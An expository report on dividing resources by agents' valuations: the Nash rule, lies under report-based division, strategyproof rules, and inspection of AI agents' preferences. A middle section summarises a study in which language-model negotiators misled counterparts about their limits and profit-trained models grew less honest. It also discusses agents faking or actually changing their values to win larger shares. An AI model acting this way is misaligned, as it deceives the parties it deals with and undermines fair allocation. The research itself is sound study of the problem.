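# Dividing resources by verified AI preferences: from misreporting to real changes of values

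## How resources can be divided by what the claimants value

Fair division is the branch of economics and mathematics that studies how to split a resource among several claimants. Its modern form dates from the 1940s, when the Polish mathematician Hugo Steinhaus described a procedure, worked out by Stefan Banach and Bronisław Knaster, for cutting a cake so that every guest gets a fair piece. The cake stands for anything that can be divided without losing its value, such as land or hours on a shared computer. Cutting it into equal sizes is easy, but as Chen, Lai and colleagues (2013) explain in *Truth, justice, and cake cutting*, the cake is not the same throughout, and one guest wants the strawberries while another wants the cookies.

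The claimants may be people, firms, states or AI agents (software systems that have preferences and act on them). Dividing a resource by what the claimants value requires finding out what they value, and with people there is usually little evidence except what they say. An AI agent's preferences are in a program, which an inspector might one day be able to read. Someone, perhaps the agent itself, might also be able to rewrite that program. Both possibilities affect how well a division by values can work.

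### Why a division might depend on values

The simplest fair procedure ignores what the claimants value and either divides the resources into equal slices or sells everything and splits the money. *On Connected Strongly-Proportional Cake-Cutting* (Jankó, Joó and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of how this can waste value. Two siblings, a farmer and the owner of a coal factory, inherit an estate that is part fertile land and part barren land that may hold coal. If they sell the estate and split the proceeds equally, each gets half the value, but if the farmer takes the fertile land and the factory owner takes the barren land, each gets more than half by their own valuation.

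If at least two claimants value parts of the resource differently, there is a division that gives every claimant more than an equal share by its own valuation. Jankó and colleagues credit this result to Lester Dubins and Edwin Spanier, who published it in 1961. The benefit can be spread over everyone, including claimants who agree with each other completely. When all claimants value every part identically, one claimant's gain is another's loss, and nobody can get more than an equal share unless somebody gets less. The better division may consist of scattered pieces, and it may not exist if every claimant insists on a single unbroken piece.

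The gain from dividing a resource by what the claimants value depends on how much their valuations differ. Suppose two claimants each place 99 percent of the value in a different half of the resource. If each receives the half it prefers, each gets 99 percent of the value by its own measure, compared with 50 percent if they split both halves equally. If each places only 51 percent of the value in its preferred half, the same division gives each a gain of one percentage point over an equal split.

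Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from a research organisation that studies the long-run effects of advanced AI, applies the idea to galaxies. Most of a future society might hold fairly ordinary moral views, while a smaller group wants to maximise total wellbeing across the universe. If the majority got the Milky Way and the smaller group got all the other reachable galaxies, both would get a future close to the best they could have hoped for. The essay lists other differences that would work the same way. Some groups might want star systems with habitable rocky planets, care more about our own solar system than about distant galaxies, or want their resources sooner.

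The case for dividing resources by values is strong only where claimants want different parts. The same essay describes a case where the method does badly. Annie and Bob both care about worship, but they worship different deities, so they want the same things for incompatible purposes. Either of them probably has more to gain from a deal with Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment. A similar problem would arise with two AI agents that each wanted as much matter and energy as possible and did not care where it came from. Even if their projects had nothing in common, each would value every region equally, so equal shares would be the best that both could get.

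### Valuations, rules and tests of fairness

An agent's *valuation* is how much it values each part of the resource. Its *aims* are what it would do with the resources it receives. Annie and Bob may have identical valuations but opposed aims, and two agents with similar aims may prefer different regions. The procedures below use only the agents' valuations.

A convenient way to write down a valuation is to give each agent 100 points to spread over the parts. *Dividing goods or bads under additive utilities* (Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues, 2016) describes a similar method on Spliddit, a website for dividing things like family heirlooms, where each user distributes 1000 points over the objects. The method assumes that values add up, so half a region is worth half its points, and two regions together are worth the sum of theirs. This rules out an agent for whom X is useless without Y, but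 the simplification is deliberate, because describing how objects complement one another is hard with six objects and hopeless with ten. Since every agent has the same total, only the relative weights count, and no agent can claim more on the grounds that it wants *everything* more than the others do.

An agent's *utility* is then the value of its share in its own points, found by multiplying each part's points by the fraction of that part the agent receives and adding up the results. A *division rule* takes everyone's valuations and returns a share for each agent.

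Chen and colleagues define the usual tests of a division. It is *proportional* if each of the n agents gets at least 1/n of the total value by its own valuation. It is *envy-free* if no agent values another's share above its own. It is *Pareto-efficient* if no other division would make one agent better off without making another worse off.

With two agents and nothing thrown away, proportionality and envy-freeness are equivalent, because an agent that holds at least 50 of its 100 points must value the other share at 50 or less. With three agents, a division can be proportional without being envy-free. *Fair Division of Indivisible Goods* (Amanatidis, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which one agent values four objects at 10, 6, 6 and 8 and receives the first. That is exactly a third of its total of 30, so the agent has its proportional share. But it envies another agent that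 holds both of the objects worth 6, because it values them at 12 together. These objects cannot be cut, which makes the problem harder in general. If two claimants want one house, for example, the division fails both tests whoever gets it. Regions that can be cut at any point avoid this problem.

The *Nash rule* chooses the division that maximises the product of the agents' utilities. Garg, Tao and Végh (2024), in *Approximating Competitive Equilibrium by Nash Welfare*, trace it to John Nash's 1950 work on bargaining. Nash proposed that a reasonable bargain should be efficient, treat the parties symmetrically, not depend on the units in which each party measures utility, and not change when options that nobody would have picked are removed. Only one solution meets all these conditions, and it maximises the product of the parties' gains compared with having no deal. The units don't matter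 because if one agent doubles all its utilities, the product doubles for every possible division, so the same division still has the highest product. The product is zero if any agent gets nothing.

A market can also produce the Nash rule's division. Every agent gets an equal budget of artificial money, and prices are set so that the agents' purchases exactly use up the resource. Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale showed in 1959 that this market and the Nash rule lead to the same division when values add up in the simple way described above. The division is envy-free because, with equal budgets, any agent could have bought any other agent's share. Garg and colleagues point out that the two divisions can differ for other kinds of preference, such as when an agent gets less and less from each further piece of a region. In that wider setting, they can guarantee only that each agent values its own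 share at least half as much as it values anyone else's. The Nash rule's freedom from envy therefore depends on additive values, and it would be a mistake to assume it for every AI agent.

### Two agents and two regions

Take a resource made of two regions, X and Y, and two agents who spread their points truthfully.

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 50 | 50 |
| Agent B | 70 | 30 |

With equal slices, each agent holds half of each region. Both have a utility of 50, and the product is 2500. If A then gives B a fiftieth of X in return for a fiftieth of Y, A loses one point and gains one, while B gains 1.4 points and loses 0.6. The swap makes B better off by 0.8 at no loss to A, and they can repeat it as long as A holds any of X and B holds any of Y. At the end, A holds all of Y, worth 50 to A, and B holds all of X, worth 70 to B, so the product is 3500.

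The Nash rule gives Y to A and X to B because no other division yields a higher product of their utilities. If A also took a fraction x of region X, A's utility would be 50 + 50x and B's would be 70(1 − x). The product would be 3500(1 − x²), which is largest when x is zero. If B instead kept all of X and took a fraction y of region Y, the product would be (50 − 50y)(70 + 30y), or 3500 − 2000y − 1500y², which falls as y increases. Every other division leaves A with some of X and B with some of Y, so the swap would improve it.

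| Division | A's utility | B's utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gets X, B gets Y | 50 | 30 | 1500 |
| Equal slices | 50 | 50 | 2500 |
| B gets X and a tenth of Y, A the rest | 45 | 73 | 3285 |
| A gets Y and a sixth of X, B the rest | 58.3 | 58.3 | 3403 |
| A gets Y, B gets X | 50 | 70 | 3500 |

The division is proportional because each agent needs at least 50, and A has 50 and B has 70. It is also envy-free because neither agent values the other's region above its own: B values A's region at 30, and A values B's at 50. In the market version, X and Y have the same price and each agent can afford one of them. B buys X, and A, which values them equally, buys Y.

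Bogomolnaia and colleagues give a quick check that also works for larger problems. An agent's ratio for a region is the points the agent puts on it divided by the agent's total utility, and whoever receives any of the region must have the highest ratio for it. For Y, the ratio is 50/50 = 1 for A and 30/70, about 0.43, for B, so Y goes to A. For X, it is 70/70 = 1 for B and 50/50 = 1 for A. The two tie, so B can keep all of X, but if A put slightly more points on X, part of it would go to A.

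The outcome is also lopsided, since B gains 20 points compared with equal slices and A gains none. Bogomolnaia and colleagues regard this as a weakness of the Nash rule, which guarantees every agent at least the worth of an equal slice but sometimes gives an agent no more than that, even where everyone could have had more. The rival rule they study, the *Egalitarian* rule, equalises the two utilities here by giving A a sixth of X on top of Y, so that each agent has 58.3. But under the Egalitarian rule, unlike the Nash rule, some agent may end up with less when there is more to divide. Neither rule is fairer in every respect, and this report uses the Nash rule from here on.

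### Two ways of learning the values

In the example the valuations were given, but in practice someone has to obtain them, in one of two ways. In the *report-based regime*, the divider applies the division rule to the valuations that agents report. Chen and colleagues take this approach, which is standard and treats each valuation as the agent's private information. In the *verification-based regime*, the divider applies the rule to valuations found by inspection. The divider can use the same rule in both regimes.

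| Moment | Report-based regime | Verification-based regime |
|---|---|---|
| Values form | Each agent comes to have a valuation and aims | The same |
| Values may change | An agent may alter its own preferences | The same |
| The divider learns the values | Each agent states a valuation, true or false | An inspector examines each agent and records the valuation found |
| Division | The divider applies the rule to the stated valuations | The divider applies the rule to the valuations found |
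| Use | Each agent uses its share according to the aims it now has | The same |

A claimant can lie when the divider is learning the values, but the lie can affect the division only in the report-based regime. Suppose A still values the regions at 50 and 50 but tells the divider 60 and 40. This is a *misreport*, a stated valuation that differs from the agent's actual one. A might well gain from the misreport, but it doesn't change A, who will use its share exactly as it would have used that share anyway. In the verification-based regime, the same misreport has no effect because an accurate inspection still finds 50 and 50.

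In a *real value change*, A alters its preferences before anyone examines them, so that it truly values X at 60 and Y at 40. The inspector correctly finds these values. A has not lied, but it may still get a larger share than it would have with its old values. A still has the new values when it uses its share, however, which may leave it worse off by the values it started with.

Does inspecting the agents' actual preferences stop manipulation of the division, or does it only shift the manipulation from lying about values to changing them?

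## Lying when the division rests on reports

A divider who cannot inspect the agents must rely on what they report about their values. Under the Nash rule, an agent then has reason to lie, because a false report can win it a larger share or protect the share it would have received if everyone had been honest.

### A profitable lie and a defence against it

In the earlier example, A values X and Y at 50 points each, B values them at 70 and 30, and honest reports give Y to A and X to B. Suppose instead that A claims to value X at 66.7 and Y at 33.3, while B stays honest. B still puts relatively more weight on X, so A still gets all of Y. If A also gets a fraction x of X, the product of the claimed utilities is (33.3 + 66.7x) × 70(1 − x), which is largest when x is a quarter. A's real utility rises from 50 to 62.5, with 50 points from Y and 12.5 from X. B keeps three quarters of X, and its utility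 falls from 70 to 52.5.

The lie works because A understates the value of the region it was going to get anyway. A claims Y is worth only 33.3 points, so the Nash rule adds pieces of X until A's share is worth 50 claimed points. In the market version, where each agent has a budget of 50, A's claim raises the price of X from 50 to 66.7 and lowers the price of Y to 33.3. A buys Y and spends its remaining 16.7 on a quarter of X, while B's whole budget now buys only three quarters of X.

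If A claims a points on X, with a between 50 and 70, it gets Y plus the fraction 1 − 50/a of X, for a real utility of 100 − 2500/a. This utility rises with a, so A gains most by claiming just under B's 70 points. If A claims more than 70, it appears to care more about X than B does, and B gets Y.

| A's claim for X | B's claim for X | What A receives | A's real utility | B's real utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
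| 50 (true) | 70 (true) | Y | 50 | 70 |
| 60 | 70 (true) | Y and 17% of X | 58.3 | 58.3 |
| 66.7 | 70 (true) | Y and 25% of X | 62.5 | 52.5 |
| 69 | 70 (true) | Y and 28% of X | 63.8 | 50.7 |
| 75 | 70 (true) | 71% of X | 35.7 | 50 |
| 50 (true) | 51 | Y | 50 | 70 |
| 50.9 | 51 | Y and 2% of X | 50.9 | 68.8 |
| 66.7 | 51 | 98% of X | 49.0 | 31.4 |

B can defend itself by understating how much it values X. If it claims 51 and 49, it still gets all of X from an honest A, so it loses nothing by lying. A dishonest A's best response is to claim just under 51, which gets it about a fiftieth of X. B then keeps about 68.6, compared with about 50 if it had told the truth to the same opponent.

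In the last row of the table, A claims 66.7 and B claims 51. Each gets mostly the wrong region, and both do worse than if they had been honest. An honest agent is safe from this because the Nash rule guarantees every agent at least half of the points it claims. The guarantee doesn't protect a liar in the same way, because the points it claims don't match its real values. B's defence is therefore reliable only if B can guess what A will claim, or can commit to its own claim first and let A respond.

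A's best lie multiplies its utility by about 1.29. Bei, Tao and colleagues (2023) proved in *The Incentive Guarantees Behind Nash Welfare in Divisible Resources Allocation* that no lie can more than double the liar's utility under the Nash rule, however many agents there are and whatever the others claim. They add that finding the best lie takes some calculation and requires information about the other agents that is often hard to get.

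### Rules under which lying never pays

A rule is *strategyproof* if no agent can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Let V be an agent's real valuation, V′ any false one, and f(V) the share the agent gets by reporting V. Then V(f(V)) ≥ V(f(V′)) must hold for every possible set of reports by the others. Both sides use the real valuation because a lie changes the agent's share but not how much the agent values any given share. A's lie shows that the Nash rule is not strategyproof.

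Some older papers on cake cutting used "strategy-proof" in a much weaker sense. As Chen and colleagues explain, Steven Brams and his co-authors applied it to any procedure in which no lie was certain to beat the truth. Cut-and-choose, in which one agent cuts the cake into two pieces and the other picks one, has this property because an agent that cuts unevenly by its own values may be left with the worse piece. But if the cutter likes every part of the cake equally and knows that the chooser wants only the cherry at one end, it can slice off just the cherry and keep nearly all the cake, instead of the half it would get by cutting honestly.

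Under the weaker standard, A's lie in the running example doesn't count against the Nash rule, because it would have left A with only 49 if B had claimed 51. This standard protects a division only against agents that don't know what the others will claim and won't risk lying based on a guess.

Chen and colleagues achieved the stronger property for valuations in which each agent wants only some parts of the cake and cares only about how much of those parts it gets. They give the example of a shared computing server that each researcher can use only at certain hours. Suppose the server is free for twelve hours. One researcher can use hours 1 to 6, another can use hours 5 to 10, and neither can use hours 11 and 12. The rule gives each researcher the hours that only that researcher wants and divides the contested hours to make the totals as equal as possible. Each researcher gets four uncontested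 hours and one contested hour, for a total of five.

If the first researcher also claims hours 11 and 12, the rule grants those hours but gives both contested hours to the second researcher to even up the totals. The first then holds six hours but can use only four. Hiding a real need doesn't help either. If the first researcher doesn't claim hours 1 and 2, the rule compensates with both contested hours, but hours 1 and 2 go unused, which again leaves four useful hours. This second safeguard depends on letting the rule waste resources. If the unclaimed hours went to the first researcher anyway, the lie would yield six useful hours.

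For valuations of this kind, the rule chooses the same divisions as the Nash rule. *When is Truthfully Allocating Chores no Harder than Goods?* (2025) credits this finding to later work, which also showed that no group of agents can gain by lying together. The Nash rule is therefore vulnerable to lying only when agents can want one part more than another, as B does with X and Y.

For general valuations, Chen and colleagues cut the cake into n pieces that every agent values at exactly 1/n of the whole, then deal out the pieces at random. An agent's expected value is 1/n whatever it reports, so no lie can raise it. But honest agents always get exactly 1/n, so they gain nothing from their differences in taste. In the running example, A and B would each have 50 points, and B would lose the extra 20 it gets from a division by values.

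Chen and colleagues left open whether a rule without chance could be both strategyproof and fair for general valuations. Bu, Song and Tao (2021), in *On Existence of Truthful Fair Cake Cutting Mechanisms*, proved that none can. No deterministic rule is both strategyproof and proportional, even if

- there are only two agents,
- each agent's valuation is constant within each of a finite number of stretches of cake,
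- each agent places some value on every part of the cake, and
- the rule may throw some of the cake away.

The result also covers rules that are very nearly proportional. The proof constructs six cake-cutting problems and shows that no rule is both strategyproof and proportional on all of them. *Truthful-in-Expectation Mechanism with Constant Maximin-Share Guarantee* (2026) describes the same divide between randomized and deterministic rules.

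These impossibility results assume that the agents' claims determine the boundaries between regions. Suppose the divider doesn't know that X and Y are different regions. It cuts every stretch that the agents describe as uniform into equal slices and always gives B the left one. If B reports honestly, it gets half of X and half of Y, worth 50. If B claims to like the whole cake equally, the divider treats the cake as one stretch and gives B the left half, which is X, worth 70. Bei and colleagues use a similar example to show why lying is harder to prevent with a cake than with a list of separate goods.

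Bu and colleagues point out that if the divider fixes the regions in advance, as in the running example, a trivial solution is to give everyone an equal slice of every region. This is strategyproof and envy-free because it ignores the agents' claims, but for the same reason it gives up everything they could gain from their differences.

A rule can use the claims and still be strategyproof, but much of the resources goes to waste. In 2013 Richard Cole, Vasilis Gkatzelis and Gagan Goel devised one that starts from the Nash division and then takes away part of each agent's share, depending on how much that agent's presence reduces the value of what the others get. In the running example, B would have had 100 points without A and has 70 with A, so A keeps 70 percent of Y, worth 35. A would have had 100 without B and has 50 with B, so B keeps half of X, also worth 35. If A claims 66.7, its Nash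 share is worth 62.5, but B's falls to 52.5, so A keeps only 52.5 percent of its share. That is worth 32.8, less than the 35 A gets by telling the truth. But the rule discards so much that both agents would have been better off with equal slices.

Bei and colleagues report that this rule always gives each agent at least 1/e (about 37 percent) of what it would get under the Nash rule. They also prove that, for regions fixed in advance, no deterministic strategyproof rule can guarantee every agent more than half. A divider must therefore accept some lying or give up much of the benefit of dividing by values, unless it can learn the values without relying on reports, such as by inspection.

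Some researchers have returned to weaker properties for this reason. Bu and colleagues require that any lie that might help an agent might also hurt it. This is stricter than the version Brams and his co-authors used, which tolerates a lie that sometimes helps and never hurts. Bu and colleagues also give an envy-free rule that meets their requirement. It cuts each uniform stretch into equal slices but rotates the order in which the agents receive them, so an agent that hides a boundary can't tell which slice it will get. *It's Not All Black and White* (2025) grades rules by how many other agents' reports an agent would have to know before it could lie without risk. These properties are useful when agents know little about one another, but less so as agents learn more.

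### Where the lying leads

Bargaining theorists have assumed that agents will lie and asked what division results. In their models, known as distortion games, each bargainer chooses a utility function to report, and a bargaining rule such as Nash's then divides the goods as if the reports were true.

The simplest case has one divisible good. Neither agent prefers one part of it to another, so they can lie only about how their utility grows as they get more. Suppose the first agent's utility from a fraction x of the good is x^a, and the second agent's utility from the rest is (1 − x)^b. An agent with an exponent below 1 is averse to risk. With an exponent of 0.5, for example, half of the good is worth 0.71 to the agent, while a coin toss for all of it is worth 0.5 on average. The Nash rule maximises the product of the two utilities, x^a(1 − x)^b. The maximum lies where a(1 − x) = bx, so the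 first agent's share is a/(a + b).

An agent with a higher exponent therefore gets more. If a is one half and b is 1, the first agent gets a third of the good by reporting truthfully and half by claiming an exponent of 1. A higher claim gets an agent more of the good whatever the other agent claims, so when the divider accepts only claims between 0 and 1, both agents claim 1 and split the good equally. Crawford and Varian (1979) established this for a single good in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*. Yakar Kannai had shown in 1977 that the same kind of lie is best with several goods, if everyone already knows how each agent ranks the bundles.

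Gómez (*Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, 2003) questions the limit on claims. An agent willing to lie about its attitude to risk has no obvious reason to stop at neutrality, and it could claim to enjoy gambling. Gómez allows such claims, but if they are too extreme for the Nash rule to apply in the usual way, a coin toss decides which agent gets everything. Under these rules, there is no single best lie, and many outcomes are stable. In one example, honest bargaining would give the more risk-averse agent a third of the goods, while the stable outcomes give it anything from a quarter to a half. An agent that can commit to its claim first can choose its preferred outcome in that range.

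If the divider asks for points, agents cannot lie about their attitude to risk. Points add up, so an agent has no way to express that attitude, and every agent in effect claims to be risk-neutral. Agents can still lie about which parts they prefer, as A and B did.

Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, studied that kind of lie for two agents and any number of goods. No claim is best against every opponent, so Sobel looked for *Nash equilibria*, sets of claims where neither agent can gain by changing its own claim alone. Their outcomes include every one that a market with equal budgets could reach if the agents traded on their real values, provided no agent can ask for more of a good than exists. The result holds for a class of bargaining rules that includes Nash's.

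In the running example, the result gives a range of outcomes. Let X cost p, let Y cost 100 − p, and give each agent a budget of 50. A likes X and Y equally. At any p from 50 to 70, Y costs no more than X, so A buys all of Y and spends the rest of its budget on X. B spends its whole budget on X. Together they buy all of X and Y. The agents can reach each of these outcomes if both claim to value X at p and Y at 100 − p. When p is 50, A gets a value of 50 and B gets 70, as they would if both were honest. When p is 70, A gets 64.3 and B gets 50.

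The agents therefore end up making identical claims, although their real values differ. Every outcome in the range is efficient by their real values, so lying need not waste anything, but B may keep its 20-point advantage or lose it entirely. Sobel's theorem doesn't determine which outcome in the range they will reach. A wants the claims to settle near 70 and B wants them near 50. If each pushes for its own favourite, they can end up in the last row of the table, where both lose.

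Tie-breaking matters a great deal here. If both agents claim 60 for X and 40 for Y, all divisions that give each of them 50 claimed points tie under the Nash rule. One of these gives A all of Y and a sixth of X, which gives both agents a real utility of 58.3. Another gives A five sixths of X and B the rest, which gives both 41.7. Since the claims are identical, the divider cannot tell from them which division is better.

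Sobel's solution was to let the agents say how they want ties broken. *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002) describes one way to do this. Each agent names a division along with its claim, and the divider uses the average of the named divisions if it is among the tied ones, and a fixed default otherwise. Without such a rule, A might have no best lie. If B is honest, claiming 69.9 is better for A than claiming 69, and 69.99 is better still, but at exactly 70 A's share depends on how the tie is broken.

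Sobel (2001), in *Manipulation of preferences and relative utilitarianism*, extended the result to any number of agents under a different rule, which puts everyone's utility on a scale from 0 to 1 and maximises the sum. Kıbrıs extended it to every bargaining rule that is efficient and leaves nobody worse off than with no deal, and to goods that everyone shares, such as a public project. Kıbrıs also confirmed that lying leads only to the market outcomes when two agents divide private goods and claim additive utilities. With three or more agents, the proof also assumes that each agent prefers any bundle with some of every good to any bundle that lacks one. Agents with additive points violate this assumption, since A is content with Y alone. With three or more such agents, the market outcomes are still equilibria, but lying may also lead to worse equilibria.

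### How people and language models misreport

These models assume that liars calculate well. Kyropoulou, Ortega and Segal-Halevi (2018), in *Fair Cake-Cutting in Practice*, tested whether people do. They recruited 136 participants, mostly undergraduates, at the University of Essex. Each participant divided eight cakes, seven times each, with one to three other players, using well-known procedures such as cut-and-choose. The other players were computer programs that always cut honestly, though the participants didn't know this. In the first five rounds with each cake, participants had to guess the other players' preferences. In the last two, they could see those preferences. A whole cake was worth 120 points, and the points from two randomly chosen rounds determined most of a participant's pay.

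Participants lied often in every procedure, and more often as the rounds went on. In the first round, only three of the eight procedures gave most participants roughly what they would have earned by being honest. Once participants could see each other's preferences, only one procedure, a complicated one for four players, still did so, and only barely.

Lying didn't always help. In cut-and-choose, where honesty earned 60 points, participants averaged 77 without knowing the other player's preferences and 87 when they knew them. But in a four-player procedure where honesty would have earned 30 points, they averaged 23 without that knowledge and 25 with it. About 80 percent made at least one move that they could have known would leave them worse off than another. For example, after seeing the chooser take the right-hand piece, some moved their next cut further to the left, which could only shrink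 the piece they would keep.

The experiment gives some support to the weaker notions of strategyproofness, since knowledge of the other players made lying more profitable in four of the eight procedures. But people lied even without that knowledge, when a cautious player would have told the truth. Kyropoulou and colleagues had also chosen the preferences so that a good lie would gain a player a lot, so the rates are weak evidence of how often people would lie when they had less to gain. The other players never lied, so nobody needed a defence like B's.

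*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) reports a comparable test on AI. Two copies of a language model haggled as buyer and seller over a cheap good such as a bag of rice. Each had a limit, which was the most the buyer would pay or the least the seller would accept. They negotiated for up to six rounds. In each round, both sent a message and a price, and they had a deal once the buyer's offer reached the seller's. The researchers tested five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba, with 320 negotiations for each. In some negotiations both sides knew both limits, in some only one side did, and in the rest each knew only its own.

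Another language model scored how honest the better-informed side was about its own limit. A score of 0 meant outright lies, 2 meant withholding information without lying, and 4 meant being helpful even against its own interest. Every model tested had an average score between 1.01 and 1.26. Scores in this range mostly reflect misleading claims and withheld information, and outright lies were rare.

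The deception didn't bring the informed side a better deal. Uninformed buyers took between 58 and 70 percent of the gain from trade, and uninformed sellers between 62 and 68 percent, although economic theory predicts that the side that knows more will capture most of it. The researchers attribute this to the uninformed side opening with an ambitious price and the informed side giving way.

This changed when Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, rewarding it only for its own profit. A trained buyer facing an untrained seller moved the price in its own favour by about 45 percent of the gain from trade, while its honesty score fell by 0.35. Trained sellers moved the price by 35 to 47 percent, and their honesty scores fell by as much as 0.72. In one set of runs, the average price exceeded what the good was worth to the buyer. When one model learned both roles by playing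 against itself, it closed fewer deals, and the two sides together lost up to 14 percent of the available gain.

Haggling over a price differs from reporting a valuation to a divider who applies a fixed rule, and the honesty scores depend on one model's judgement. The trained model was rewarded only for profit, not for deception itself, yet it became less honest as it got better at making money. This result carries over best, because an AI agent trained to get as much as it can from a report-based division would be under similar pressure.

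Suppose A really came to value X at 66.7 and Y at 33.3, and reported this honestly. The divider would receive the same numbers as when A lied, so it would give A the same share, all of Y and a quarter of X. As long as lying carries no penalty, an agent therefore doesn't need to change its values to influence the divider. It can get whatever share a real change would bring by pretending to have changed, and then use that share to pursue its original values.

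## What an inspection of preferences can establish

When the divider relies on reports, an agent can pretend to have different values without giving anything up. An inspection can make the pretence require a large sacrifice or make it impossible. The divider's gain from an inspection depends on which false valuations it exposes and how much it reveals about the true ones.

### The cost of passing as another type

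Mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules for agents with private information, calls that information an agent's *type*. Here, an agent's type is its valuation. Kephart and Conitzer (2015), in *Complexity of Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs*, write c(t, t′) for what it costs an agent of type t to pass as type t′. The cost covers whatever effort the agent needs to look exactly like an honest agent of type t′. Honesty is free, so c(t, t) = 0. Different assumptions about the other costs give different settings:

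- In ordinary reporting, every cost is 0. This is the report-based regime.
- Under *partial verification*, every cost is either 0 or infinite, so an agent can imitate some types freely and others not at all.
- With costly misreporting, the costs can take any value. Kephart (2017), in *The Revelation Principle for Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs*, gives the examples of a minor who buys a fake driver's licence and a student who learns tricks for guessing on an exam.

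The verification-based regime, in its ideal form, makes the cost of passing as any other type infinite.

An agent now gains nothing by lying as long as V(f(V)) ≥ V(f(V′)) − c(V, V′) for every false valuation V′, where V is its real valuation and f(V) is the share it gets by reporting V. This is the earlier condition for a strategyproof rule, with the cost of lying, c(V, V′), subtracted from the value of the share the agent would get by lying.

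In the running example, A can gain up to 14.3 points under the Nash rule by overstating X while B is honest. Suppose the inspection makes A lose a fixed amount, in A's own points, for each point of exaggeration.

| Cost per point of exaggeration | A's best claim for X | Gain from the division | Cost of the lie | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | just under 70 | 14.3 | 0 | 14.3 |
| 0.5 | just under 70 | 14.3 | 10 | 4.3 |
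| 0.75 | 57.7 | 6.7 | 5.8 | 0.9 |
| 1 or more | 50 (true) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first point of exaggeration gains A about one point of real value, and each further point gains it less. So if A loses one point of value for each point it exaggerates, it has no incentive to exaggerate, though it still could. If it loses only half a point for each, it exaggerates as much as before but keeps less of the gain.

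Caragiannis and colleagues studied another version in 2012, in which any agent can lie but the inspector catches a lie with some probability. If A loses its whole share when caught, its best lie yields 64.3 points when undetected, while honesty always yields 50. Lying stops being better on average once the chance of getting caught reaches about 22 percent. This assumes that the inspector catches a small exaggeration as often as a large one, which is unlikely if the measurements are noisy.

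### Why the revelation principle can fail

*Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design* (Green and Laffont, 1986) introduced partial verification, in which an agent's true type determines which messages it can send. *Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information* (Strausz, 2017) gives the example of someone with ten dollars in their pocket, who can claim to have twenty but can't produce that much.

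Green and Laffont found that this undermines the *revelation principle*, one of the main tools of mechanism design. The principle states that if a rule can achieve an outcome with agents who lie, some other rule can achieve it with honest agents. The argument is simple when agents can lie freely. If agents of a certain type always do best by telling a particular lie, the designer can write a new rule that treats their honest report as that lie. They then get the same outcome by being honest and no longer have a reason to lie.

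Kephart gives a small example where this doesn't work. Pam is selling a crate of produce that is fresh, decent or rotten, and Beth wants to buy it unless it is rotten. A sale is worth 20 to Pam. Beth can only look at the crate, and Pam can improve its appearance with dyes and scents, at these costs:

| True state | To look fresh | To look decent | To look rotten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 0 | 0 | 0 |
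| Decent | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Rotten | 30 | 10 | 0 |

If Beth accepts every crate that looks fresh or decent, Pam will spend 10 to make a rotten crate look decent and come out 10 ahead. So Beth should accept only crates that look fresh. Pam will then spend 10 to dye a decent crate so it looks fresh, but she won't spend 30 to disguise a rotten one. Beth gets exactly the crates she wants, but only because Pam disguises the decent ones.

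No rule that rewards honesty can do as well. To reward Pam for not disguising a decent crate, Beth would have to accept crates that look decent, and a rotten crate can be made to look decent for 10. The usual argument that an honest rule can do as well fails here because treating "decent" as if it were "fresh" lets in rotten crates, which Pam can afford to disguise as decent but not as fresh.

*Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer, 2021) shows that when every type wants the same outcomes, the revelation principle holds if and only if imitation is transitive. This means that if one type can pass as a second, and the second can pass as a third, then the first can pass as the third.

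An inspection of preferences could easily violate this condition. Suppose an inspector can't detect a misstatement of ten points or less. An agent that values X at 50 can then pass as one that values it at 60, and an agent at 60 can pass as one at 70, but an agent at 50 can't pass as one at 70. A divider who takes the measurements at face value might do worse than one who expects every agent to exaggerate as far as the inspection allows. Zhang and colleagues also proved that, without the revelation principle, finding the best rule is NP-hard even with only two possible outcomes, so no known method solves all large cases quickly.

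Strausz restores the principle by separating what an agent claims from the evidence it presents. Pam could say truthfully that her crate is decent, and the rule would then require her to show one that looks fresh. She would have no reason to lie about its quality, but she would still have to pay for the dye. Kephart points out that this doesn't help the designer much, because the hard part is deciding which evidence to demand from whom.

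These problems disappear if the inspection is perfect. No type can then pass as any other, so imitation is trivially transitive, and the divider can apply any rule it likes to the valuations it finds.

### What verification makes possible in fair division

If the inspection is perfect, the divider can use the Nash rule without losing anything to liars. A and B then get 50 and 70 points, compared with 35 each under the strategyproof rule in *Mechanism Design for Fair Division* (Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel, 2012).

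Verification can also remove the need for punishments. Greco and Scarcello (2012) show this in *Mechanisms for Fair Allocation Problems* for goods that can't be divided, when money can be used to even out the shares. They were motivated by an Italian assessment of research from 2004 to 2010. Researchers scored their own publications, and each university then submitted up to three per researcher, chosen to maximise the total score. The university could count a joint paper for only one of its co-authors. The national evaluation agency then scored the submitted papers itself, and its scores determined the university's funding. Because the university also divided credit and money internally, co-authors had reason to misstate the quality of their papers.

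Without verification, no rule can simultaneously give researchers a reason to be honest, divide the credit fairly and pay out exactly what comes in. Greco and Scarcello found a rule that does all three by setting the payments after the agency's scores are known. It divides the total according to the *Shapley value*, a standard formula based on how much each participant adds to the groups it could join. A researcher's self-assessment can still affect which papers the university submits, but the researcher gains nothing by misstating it.

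The rule never penalises anyone for a self-assessment that differs from the agency's score. Greco and Scarcello wanted to avoid such penalties because a difference may only reflect the evaluator's judgement, and penalising professors for it would lead to endless disputes. Similarly, if an inspection of an AI agent is noisy, a mismatch between the agent's report and the inspector's finding is poor evidence that the agent lied. The rule's main drawback is that the exact payments become very hard to calculate with many researchers, though Greco and Scarcello also give faster approximations.

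Ceppi, Kash and Frongillo (2019), in *Partial Verification as a Substitute for Money*, study how little verification is enough to replace payments, since not every lie needs to be checked. In one of their examples, a government awards business licences for different cities and can check whether a company has enough stock to serve the cities it wins. Earlier work found that this check alone can replace payments if each company wants one particular set of cities, but not if a company would be content with any of several sets.

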